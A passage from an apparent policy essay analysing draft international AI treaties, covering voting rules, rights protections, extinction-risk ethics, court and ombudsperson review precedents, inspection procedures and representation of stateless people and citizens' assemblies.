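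Enforcing these commitments would take two thirds of the votes, so the United States, which has 52%, could block their enforcement against itself. A two-thirds vote can also remove a country's good standing, and the country then loses the protection of these commitments. If a country lost its standing because its government had trained too large a model, its people would lose their protection from persecution, even though a human right should not depend on a government's good behaviour.

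The Vienna Convention offers a partial remedy. Under Articles 36 and 37, a treaty can give rights to a non-party, and if the parties intended those rights to be irrevocable, they cannot revoke them without the non-party's consent. MacAskill's draft could state this intention in one sentence. It would also need to stop members from deciding which countries are in good standing, because they could otherwise remove a country's protection by ruling that it no longer qualifies.

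MacAskill also wants limits on the model specification so that the AI is loyal to no single country or person. But the draft treaty gives this only as an example of a limit that members might adopt by a two-thirds majority. The United States could block its adoption, and another such majority could later repeal it. The wording would also allow an AI loyal to the nine founders jointly, at everyone else's expense.

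Neither the September treaty nor the November agreement has a general human rights clause. The main individual right in both is protection for whistleblowers who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Parties must prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and any contract that forbids such reports is void. The council decides whether a party has mistreated a whistleblower, so under the November agreement the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The duty to offer asylum is harder to block, because another party can take in a whistleblower without a council vote.

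Other researchers get much weaker safeguards. The September treaty, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets the agency monitor where AI researchers are as well as where they work. The November agreement drops the monitoring of their whereabouts, but it lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews with foreign inspectors "to ensure no misconduct", which could stop the researcher from reporting that state. Penalties for forbidden research must be proportionate, but neither draft guarantees a fair trial or an appeal.

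Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of the agreement for authoritarian ends. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, and argue that an unrestricted race to superintelligence would carry a far greater risk of tyranny. Even if they are right about the race, that doesn't justify leaving out a rights clause, which would do little to weaken the training ban.

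Both drafts also limit the use of force. They forbid annexation and regime change, and require attackers to keep civilian harm low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law would still apply, and it is stricter. It prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires.

The limits on force also depend on a definition that is easy to change. Both drafts assume that any unauthorised training above the permitted limit is aimed at superintelligence, and that assumption justifies an attack. If the council lowers the limit, more data centres become possible targets. Under the September treaty, an ordinary majority can widen the reach of the article on force in this way, even though a single state can block an amendment to the article itself.

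| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI: no persecution or violation of sovereignty | Two thirds of the votes, so never against the United States | Two thirds of the votes; the main text adds six of the nine founders |
| Intelsat for AGI: an AI loyal to no single country or person | The same, if members adopt the limit | The same |
| September treaty: whistleblower protection, no annexation | A council majority | All parties; one can block |
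| November agreement: whistleblower protection, no annexation | The United States and China together | The United States and China together |

Annexation would remain illegal even if the ban on it were deleted, because general international law also forbids it. General international law does not require whistleblower protection, so the United States and China could remove that protection by agreement, perhaps after an embarrassing leak.

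### A 1% chance of everyone's death

Suppose a council permits a training run that adds a 1% chance of killing everyone. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 83 million, though by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that industry should expose no member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The council would be exposing everyone to 100 times that annual limit.

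Article 6 of the Covenant gives every human being a right to life and forbids taking life arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in 2018 that a state can violate this right by creating or tolerating a foreseeable threat to life, even if nobody dies. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but are not binding. On this reading, the decision could breach the right to life of every living person, including people in the states that voted for it, because their governments could not consent on their behalf. Those states would be responsible for the breach, since the council is not a party to the Covenant.

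A claim that an AI project violated the right to life under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would be difficult. More than 6,000 people in the Netherlands complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that plans to deploy nuclear cruise missiles there endangered their lives. In 1993 the committee declined to hear the case because they faced no existing or imminent threat. The danger from an AI might remain uncertain until it killed everyone, leaving no time for a claim that met this test. People outside the United States would face a further obstacle in claims against it, because it holds that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory. People not yet born could not claim a right under Article 6, although extinction would prevent them from ever living. States could also argue that the risk was not arbitrary because the AI would save lives.

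That defence leads to an ethical dispute about when anyone may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Consequentialists compare the expected gains and losses. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI halved that number, it would save more than 83 million lives within three years. If the council instead waited two years and the delay cut the risk to 0.1%, 60 million people whom the AI would have saved would die, but the lower risk would save about 75 million lives in expectation. A three-year delay would lead to 90 million such deaths and so would not be worthwhile. These figures count only people alive today. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept a far longer delay.

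Philosophers who start from rights object that saving some people does not justify risking the lives of others. They must then decide which risks are small enough to allow. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pointed out that nearly every activity carries some chance of harming others, so banning all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. He considered letting people impose certain risks if they compensate those exposed, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

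Contractualists ask whether the decision can be justified to each person separately. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging this by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a healthy 20-year-old about 0.1% or less. If the AI would soon cure most diseases, the older person might accept the 1% risk, while the younger one could reasonably prefer to wait for a safer system. Under this view, the 20-year-old's objection still counts even if most people disagree. However, looking only at individual prospects treats a separate 1% risk to each person the same as a 1% risk to everyone at once, though only the second could end humanity.

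Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed in 2003 that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. People accept danger from other drivers, for example, because they can use the roads too. By this test, MacAskill's plan would be hard to justify to people in countries that are not in good standing, because they would share any risk of extinction but receive neither profits nor access to the AI.

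A fair vote can plausibly authorise risks like those of road traffic, since no large society gets everyone's consent to anything. This argument is much weaker when governments vote on behalf of people they never asked, and when the losers cannot reverse the decision at the next election. A vote among a treaty's members also gives them no authority over the citizens of countries that have not joined.

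An absolute ban on imposing such risks would not solve the problem either. If a less careful developer outside the treaty would otherwise build the same system with a 2% risk, refusing permission could endanger more people than granting it. A treaty could instead set a maximum risk that no vote could exceed, measured against what would probably happen if the council did nothing. But the risk would be hard to estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Others put the chance far lower. A majority that could choose who estimated the risk could get around the limit without amending the treaty.

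## Review by courts, panels and independent officials

A limit on a body's powers protects people only if someone outside the majority can rule that the majority has broken it. That could be a judge, an expert panel or a single official with a mandate to investigate. The UN Security Council's sanctions on suspected terrorists are a useful case because they began with no outside review, and the Council added some under pressure from a court.

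### The terrorist sanctions lists

Since 2001 the UN Security Council has kept a list of people and groups it links to al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. UN members must freeze their assets and refuse them entry. A committee of the 15 states on the Council adds names by consensus, often relying on intelligence that the accused cannot see. Removing a name originally needed consensus too, so the state that had proposed it could block the removal on its own. People on the list could not apply for removal themselves and had to persuade a government to apply for them.

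The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets within days. That December he asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation that froze them. The lower court refused in 2005 because it held that it could review a Security Council measure only against peremptory norms.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. The judges reviewed the EU's own regulation and claimed no power over the Security Council. They found that nobody had told Kadi the case against him or let him answer it. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

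The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued again. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that a listing needs at least one reason that is specific and rests on solid facts. The EU had no evidence to show the judges, so Kadi won. The ruling came more than 11 years after his first complaint and nine months after the UN removed him from its own list.

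The 2008 judgment applied only within the EU, and other countries still had to freeze Kadi's money. But it meant that EU states might have to disobey either the Security Council or their own court. Many lawyers see the Kadi case as a main reason the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009. This independent official reviews requests for removal from this sanctions list.

A person or organisation on the list can now apply directly for removal. Under rules the Council adopted in 2011, the Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and two months discussing the case with the applicant, and can extend both periods. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee, which has about a month to consider the case. If the report recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days later unless the committee decides by consensus to keep them. The whole process takes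 about nine months without extensions.

Before this change, one state could keep a name on the list, while now all 15 committee members must agree to overrule a recommendation to remove it. But if the committee can't reach consensus, any member can have the question sent to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The sanctions stay in force until the Council decides, so a permanent member might be able to keep someone on the list by vetoing the removal. In the office's first decade, no state used this route to defeat a recommendation.

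By March 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had completed 100 cases, according to the United Nations (2024). Applicants won 70 of them, which took 65 people and 28 organisations off the list. Over the next six months one more person was removed and one stayed on, with four cases pending (a later report, United Nations, 2024). The 70% success rate does not show how many of those listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there are good grounds for the listing today. Someone who has left a terrorist group can therefore win even if the original decision was right. People with weak cases may also be less likely to apply.

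The Ombudsperson is less secure than a judge. The mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), the Ombudsperson said that the post carries no authority over its support staff. It also comes without a UN travel document, and some states refuse to recognise UN immunity without one. This is a risk for someone who must travel to interview terrorism suspects. Governments also choose which intelligence to share. In the 2013 judgment, the EU's judges said that the UN's procedures, even after the improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

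An AI agency could blacklist a chip dealer or data-centre operator in much the same way, and an official like the Ombudsperson would give the company a real chance of getting off the list. But nine months is a long wait for a company that cannot buy chips. The Ombudsperson also has no power to help a state under sanctions, or anyone harmed by a council decision that does not name them.

### Where complaints fail

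An outvoted state cannot sue an international organisation at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because only states can be parties to the court's contested cases. The court can give an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised body requests one, but a majority that controls the body can often block the request. Advisory opinions are not binding unless a separate treaty makes them so.

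Even so, one such opinion led an assembly to reverse a majority's decision. In 1959 the assembly of the UN's new maritime organisation elected a 14-member safety committee. The founding treaty reserved at least eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations. Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet and Panama the eighth-largest, but the assembly rejected both. Several traditional shipping nations argued that foreigners really owned those fleets. The assembly then agreed to consult the ICJ, which ruled in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the election had broken the treaty. The following year the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included both countries.

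That success depended on the majority's willingness to ask the question and accept the answer. Even a binding judgment can fail against a great power. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

The immunity of international organisations in national courts can leave victims without a remedy. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people. About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in November 2011. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a commission to hear such claims, but the UN never set one up. In February 2013 it told the victims that it would not consider their claims, because this would mean reviewing political and policy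 matters.

The victims then sued in New York. A federal judge dismissed their case in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016 that the UN kept its immunity even though it had offered no other way to settle the claims. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected, but donors gave only a small part of the money. If an AI agency had the same immunity, people harmed by its inspectors or by a model it had released could also receive an apology but little or no compensation.

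Victims can sometimes sue a member state instead of the international body. Relatives of people killed in the 1995 Srebrenica massacre failed to overcome the UN's immunity in Dutch courts. But in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men, whom its peacekeepers had not allowed to stay in their compound. Such lawsuits work best when one state's personnel caused the harm. It would be much harder to hold a state liable for casting one of eight votes.

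Some organisations provide a complaints panel instead of a court. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 for people who believe that the bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies. The panel's three members serve a single five-year term and can never work for the bank again, so they have little to gain from pleasing it. In 1999 a campaign group complained about a Chinese project to move some 58,000 poor farmers, most of them not Tibetan, onto land that Tibetans and Mongols regarded as theirs. The panel's report was highly critical, and in July 2000 China withdrew its request for the bank's money but said it would go ahead with its own funds. A similar panel could stop a joint AI project from supplying a government with a model for persecution, though it could not stop that government from finding another.

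### Review before action

A court cannot undo an extinction or a war that began with a mistaken air strike, so the most dangerous decisions must be reviewed before they take effect. But this delay can give a violator time to hide the evidence, so treaty drafters must decide who has to get votes while the review is under way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* puts the burden on those who want to stop an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The director-general checks that the request is complete and gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The executive council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Cancelling requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, or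 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

In the AI drafts, those who want an inspection must get the council's approval. Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a majority, while the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires consensus. The table applies each draft's rule to that draft's proposed council, and the chemical weapons rule to a council of 15.

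| Rule | When the inspection goes ahead | Fewest members that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons rule, council of 15 | Unless 12 vote against it within 12 hours | 12, excluding the accuser and the accused |
| September 2025 treaty, council of 15 | If 8 vote for it | 8, possibly including the accused |
| November 2025 agreement, council of two | If both the United States and China agree | 1, possibly the accused |

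Under the chemical weapons rule, if the accuser and the accused both sit on a council of 15, only the other 13 members can vote. Stopping the inspection takes 12 votes, so it goes ahead if any two of the 13 don't vote to stop it.

Both AI drafts also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors, so it could perhaps delay an inspection by rejecting one team after another. Under the drafts, the agency must maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent such delays if states had to approve the names in advance and could not withdraw their approval later. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general designates the team.

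The chemical weapons rule makes harassment easy. If an AI treaty copied it, a state could demand inspections of a rival's data centres mainly to learn how they work, and would need very few allies. The convention lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. After an inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and should pay some of the costs. Paying for travel and salaries would hardly deter a government that hoped to learn the design of a rival's AI systems. An AI treaty could instead suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections.

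No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is unclear how well the rule would work in a real dispute. States may have been reluctant to accuse another state publicly without proof, or may have feared retaliation. The rule still seems better suited to detecting secret AI training than the rules in the drafts, because an unnecessary inspection usually does less harm than a missed violation.

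The use of force and the release of a dangerous model should instead be blocked by default until an independent reviewer agrees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. Staff could also raise formal objections through a representative, who would keep their names secret. An international project could adopt both ideas, but its members would have to agree on who appoints the board.

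### The removal of José Bustani

How a body's members appoint and dismiss an independent official can matter more than the official's formal powers. In 1997, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's members unanimously gave him a second four-year term in May 2000, to run until May 2005, but less than a year into that term the United States was trying to remove him.

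The United States accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraqi membership would have led to inspections there, and he believes this would have weakened the US case for war.

On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the executive council to call for Bustani's resignation. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two thirds of all council members, or 28 of 41. The United States then called a special session of the conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

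The two results differ largely because the two bodies count abstentions differently. The conference requires two thirds of the members present and voting, and Bustani's opponents had 87% of the votes cast. In the council they had 77% of the votes cast, which would have been enough under the conference's rule. If the conference had counted abstentions, the 48 votes for dismissal, out of 98 states taking part, would have fallen well short of two thirds, so the many governments that abstained allowed the dismissal to pass.

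Bustani complained in July 2002 to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's authority over staff complaints in 1997, but it argued that its director-general was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision no tribunal could review. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the motives are political and the organisation's highest body makes it.

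The judges also found the conference's stated reason for dismissing Bustani, a "lack of confidence" in him, extremely vague. They wrote that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had not been given that chance.

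In July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote, the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, minus what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for the injury to him and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had appointed a successor in 2002. The majority therefore still got a new director-general, and the organisation paid about three years' salary in compensation. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that it can look like a new form of judicial review over an organisation's political bodies, although a director-general is also an employee. An employment tribunal would not help a state outvoted in the same conference.

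The director-general in the AI drafts would be vulnerable to similar pressure. The September treaty lets two thirds of the council recall this official, and under the November agreement the United States and China can do so together. Neither draft limits the reasons for recall or requires a hearing. The term is four years and renewable once, so a director-general who wanted a second term would have reason to avoid offending the council. A single longer term would remove that incentive. The agency could also accept the ILO tribunal's authority by declaration, as the OPCW did. To prevent a repeat of the Bustani case, the treaty would also have to keep the director-general in office until the tribunal had ruled.

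### Disputes and emergency powers in the AI drafts

The two drafts handle complaints in almost the same way. Suppose Kenya suspects another party of hiding a data centre. Kenya notifies that state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Kenya is not satisfied, it can ask the executive council to help resolve the complaint. The council may have the agency's staff gather documents and may hold closed technical sessions. If the council finds a violation, it can respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to recommending the use of force.

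These deadlines bind only the accused state. The council has no deadline, although Scher and colleagues hope the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before attacking. The article on disputes does not require the council to give reasons, show the accused state all the evidence or allow an appeal. Companies and individuals cannot bring complaints. If the agency keeps delaying a state's planned training run, the state can appeal under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, but only to the agency's director or the council.

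MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. This fits a dispute between Kenya and Brazil reasonably well, but not a complaint against the United States or China, which would be judging their own conduct. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires the council's reviews of attacks on data centres to be reported to the conference of all parties, but gives the conference no power to reverse the council's finding.

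Both drafts take their procedure, including the council's role, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither sends disputes to an outside court. The commentary on Article XI of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft notes that the convention encourages its parties to refer cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. By contrast, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, suggests "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a joint laboratory.

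Existing organisations offer more developed models. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization settles disputes between the organisation's member states, but a council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is binding. In 2020, the court rejected appeals by Saudi Arabia and three other states seeking to stop the council from hearing Qatar's complaint that they had closed their airspace to its aircraft.

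A special chamber of judges can hear claims from states and mining contractors that the International Seabed Authority has broken its treaty or misused its powers. The judges cannot replace the authority's discretion with their own or strike down its general rules. A court for an AI agency with the same restrictions could overturn an unfair sanction on one company but could not cancel a reckless training limit that applied to everyone.

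Members can also disable a court by leaving it without judges. Appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body require consensus, and the United States blocked them until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear cases. Since then, a state that loses a trade dispute has been able to avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. An AI treaty could prevent this by keeping judges in office until their successors are appointed.

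The director-general's emergency power also lacks outside review. It allows 30-day changes to the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. Some power of this kind is sensible, because a dangerous new training method could spread before 15 governments had time to assess it.

However, neither text limits emergency changes to making the rules stricter. A director-general could raise the training limit, arguing that a non-party was getting ahead, and 30 days may be enough to do permanent damage. If 16 H100 chips perform 10²² operations in a week, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 30 days, or 270 times the normal limit. The council could restore the old limit on day 31, but any model trained by then would still exist.

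Emergency changes that tighten the rules can do harm too, because a sudden cut in the limit could make a lawful training run a target overnight. The drafts also do not forbid a director-general from reissuing a change when it expires. Under the November agreement, the United States or China may be able to veto an emergency change before the 30 days are over, though the wording is unclear. Other parties have no such power. Drafters could limit emergency changes to stricter rules, forbid repeats without a council vote and let any affected state take its case to an independent panel within days.

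### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that giving judges the last word makes decisions fairer. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he observed that judges, like other people, disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that they settle their disagreements by majority vote. In the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, for example, the judges split seven to seven on whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote settled that the court could not give a definite answer. Waldron argued that if majority decisions are suspect, moving the vote from many elected representatives to a few unelected judges doesn't solve the problem.

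He also questioned what people mean by the tyranny of the majority. The people who lose a vote are often not the people whose rights are at stake. It is more worrying when the majority votes for its own interests and the losers are also the victims. An AI council would come close to this if states with leading companies regularly outvoted the states exposed to the risk.

Waldron limited his argument against judicial review to societies with a working democracy, including a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage, where most citizens take minority rights seriously. An international AI body would not meet these conditions. Some member states would not hold free elections, and citizens could not vote out a council that had harmed them. A government that persecutes a minority at home is also unlikely to defend that minority's rights abroad. The case for outside review is therefore stronger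 for such a body than for the democracies Waldron described.

His objection still matters for the choice of judges. ICJ judges need majorities in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, so the governments they may have to restrain also elect them. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that these judges favour their own countries and countries of similar wealth. If such a court decided whether a training run was too dangerous, its judges might largely vote as the council did, and as lawyers they would have no special skill in estimating the risk.

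Judges are better placed to review a council's procedure than its technical judgments. In the Kadi case, they did not need to know how to fight terrorism to see that Kadi had never had a chance to answer the accusations against him. Before an AI agency's council permitted a dangerous training run, a court could require it to disclose its evidence, hear the states that the run might harm and obtain an independent risk estimate. The court could suspend the permission until the council had done so. But a determined majority could complete every step and still approve the run.

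## People whom no member state speaks for

Voting thresholds, vetoes and most courts in international bodies protect governments. They can still leave most people outvoted, and they do nothing for people who have no state.

### Majorities of majorities

Suppose five states of five citizens each decide by simple majority, and each government votes as most of its citizens wish. A proposal passes if three states support it, and a state supports it if three of its citizens do. Nine people out of 25, or 36%, can therefore impose a decision that the other 16 oppose. With m states of n citizens each, both odd numbers, the smallest winning share is

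¼ (1 + 1/m)(1 + 1/n),

which falls towards one quarter as the numbers grow. Each extra layer halves the share again. If equal regions each sent one delegate to a council, and each delegate followed a majority of the region's states, about an eighth of the people could be enough. Requiring two thirds of the states in the two-layer case raises the share only to about one third.

Real states also differ enormously in size. The table adds up the 2026 populations of the smallest UN members, using Worldometer's figures, which come from UN data. The world total of 8.3 billion comes from *All countries*, published by INED, the French demographic institute. The last column assumes that each government follows a bare majority at home.

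| Smallest UN members | People | Share of humanity | Share that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, a simple majority | 285 million | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 129, two thirds | 727 million | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 65, enough to block a two-thirds vote | 78 million | 0.9% | 0.5% |

States with a smaller combined population than the United States could win a simple majority, and states with less than half of India's population could win a two-thirds majority. A two-thirds rule would also let states with under 1% of humanity block a measure that protected everyone else.

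These figures are limits, and such votes are unlikely because the smallest 97 members include Norway, Singapore, Laos and Tuvalu, which have little in common on AI. A more practical consequence is that India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have 51% of the world's people but would cast only 7 of 193 votes.

### People without a delegate

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, whose 1982 citizenship law leaves most of them stateless. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape Myanmar's army. Neither government's delegate answers to the Rohingya. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar refugees' personal data, collected jointly with the UN refugee agency, without their informed consent. The agency disputed parts of this account. It counts about 4.4 million stateless people worldwide and thinks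 the true number is higher.

Other people have a government that cannot join the governing body. Taiwan has 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a UN member. An AI agency open only to UN members could regulate Taiwan's main industry without hearing from its government.

People not yet born are the largest group that no member state speaks for. At the current rate of about 133 million births a year, a treaty that lasted 30 years would govern roughly 4 billion people born after governments signed it.

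Even people whose state belongs to a governance body may find that its delegate does not speak for them. IPS Journal points out that few countries have an AI ministry, so it is unclear which official would represent each state in a new body. A trade ministry and a human rights office might vote in opposite ways. At the Security Council's AI meeting in September 2026, the journal adds, nobody from civil society or the global South spoke apart from member states' delegates, and no women did.

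### The count of 118 absent states

Many states have also had no part in writing the rules. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), 118 of the 193 UN members were absent from all seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven took part in every one. The report reached a preprint server in November 2026, but it takes the figure from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

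The Advisory Body sampled seven initiatives from 2019 to 2024: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It counted a state only if the state itself took part, so membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. In the African group, 48 of 54 states took part in none of the seven. The same was true of 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in the Eastern European group. All 29 states in the Western group took part in at least one.

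The choice of sample explains part of this result. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven states could have taken part in all seven initiatives. The G20 also restricts its membership. The sample excludes regional initiatives, two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which covers 193 countries according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, like most of the seven initiatives.

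The figure is also out of date, because Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia are among the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The count is still good evidence that rich countries wrote the early rules without most of Africa, and governments still complain about this. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Admitting all 118 states would answer Pakistan's complaint, but it would not help the Rohingya.

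### Seats for people and groups

A second chamber with votes weighted by population would correct the imbalance between small and large states. If a measure needed support from a majority of states and from states with most of the world's people, the smallest share of humanity that could pass it would rise from 1.7% to just over 25%. The share would not rise further because each government would still cast one vote for its whole population, as governments already do under existing double-majority rules.

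Direct elections could go further, since a minority within a country could elect its own members. In a chamber of 700 seats, each seat would represent about 12 million people. India would have about 125 seats and Kenya five. Of the 193 UN members, 112 have too few people for a full seat. China would have about 119 seats, and its government would in effect choose who filled them. Elections also don't guarantee a scattered minority its share. The EU has about 6 million Roma, enough for nine or ten of the 720 seats in the European Parliament, but Roma have never held more than a few.

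The International Labour Organization gives votes to groups that are not states. Each member country sends two government delegates, one workers' delegate and one employers' delegate to the organization's annual conference, and all four vote independently. Adopting a labour convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. Governments have half the votes, so they cannot adopt a convention alone. Workers have a quarter, so governments and employers together can adopt one over their opposition.

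In the International Labour Organization (ILO), governments nominate the workers' and employers' delegates, but must agree on them with the country's most representative organisations. This works poorly where the state controls the unions. It also favours people who already have an organisation, and about 60% of the world's workers have informal jobs, which few unions cover. Organised groups can also obstruct the ILO's work. In 2012 the employers' group said that ILO conventions did not protect the right to strike, and the dispute stopped the ILO's conference from examining individual countries' violations that year. In an AI agency, the employers' seats might go to a few large AI companies, which could use them to delay a limit on training AI models.

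The Arctic Council, a forum of eight states, has six Indigenous organisations as Permanent Participants. They take part in meetings and the states must consult them fully, but only the states decide, by consensus. Several of these organisations represent peoples who live in more than one country, such as the Inuit and the Saami, so this model suits a group like the Roma better than a seat tied to one state. However, a government can still put pressure on an organisation in its own country. In November 2012 Russia suspended the organisation that represents its northern Indigenous peoples. The organisation resumed work the next year under a leader closer to the government, and in 2022 it publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine. A persecuted group's seat in an AI agency would need protection from the government that persecutes it, for example by letting members in exile choose the delegate.

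### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids the question of who should nominate delegates, because a lottery picks them. According to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, organisers usually send invitations at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

The first global assembly met in 2021 to discuss climate change. Its organisers chose 100 members with a lottery based on NASA's map of population density (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Unlike electoral rolls, a map includes refugee camps even if no state recognises the people inside as citizens. But the organisers still need local partners who can recruit in the camps, and a hostile government can keep those partners out.

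Proposals to do the same for AI soon followed. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly alongside local ones, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) compared a permanent assembly with lighter options, such as regional panels that comment before summits. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a lasting institution was being set up, with climate as its first subject.

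The most ambitious plan is the Global AI Assembly (GAIA), proposed in One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. One Project was co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, a co-founder of the software company Asana. Assemblies chosen by lottery, with expert briefings and trained facilitators, would set AI's goals, decide which risks are unacceptable and settle how to share the wealth it creates. A technical body, accountable to the assemblies, would turn these decisions into enforceable standards. GAIA would also hold public shares in large AI companies. Local assemblies would handle local matters, such as whether to allow a data centre, and pass their views upward.

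One Project compares GAIA to the IAEA, but states govern the IAEA, while GAIA's mandate would come from citizens. Enforcement would still depend mostly on governments, through chip controls, laws and taxes. The few states that control the chip supply could therefore effectively veto a decision by ignoring it. One Project argues that GAIA could work without China, but it does not explain whether the lottery would include the 17% of humanity who live there.

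The plan has no stated assembly size, no voting threshold and no special protection for minorities. One Project would also use referendums to ratify some decisions reached by deliberation, so a hostile majority might make the final decision. In 2009, for example, 57.5% of Swiss voters chose to ban new minarets in a country where Muslims were about 5% of the population. One Project's evidence that assemblies have real power is also uneven. It describes the proposals of France's climate convention as binding, but the French government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them.

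### Two public deliberations on AI

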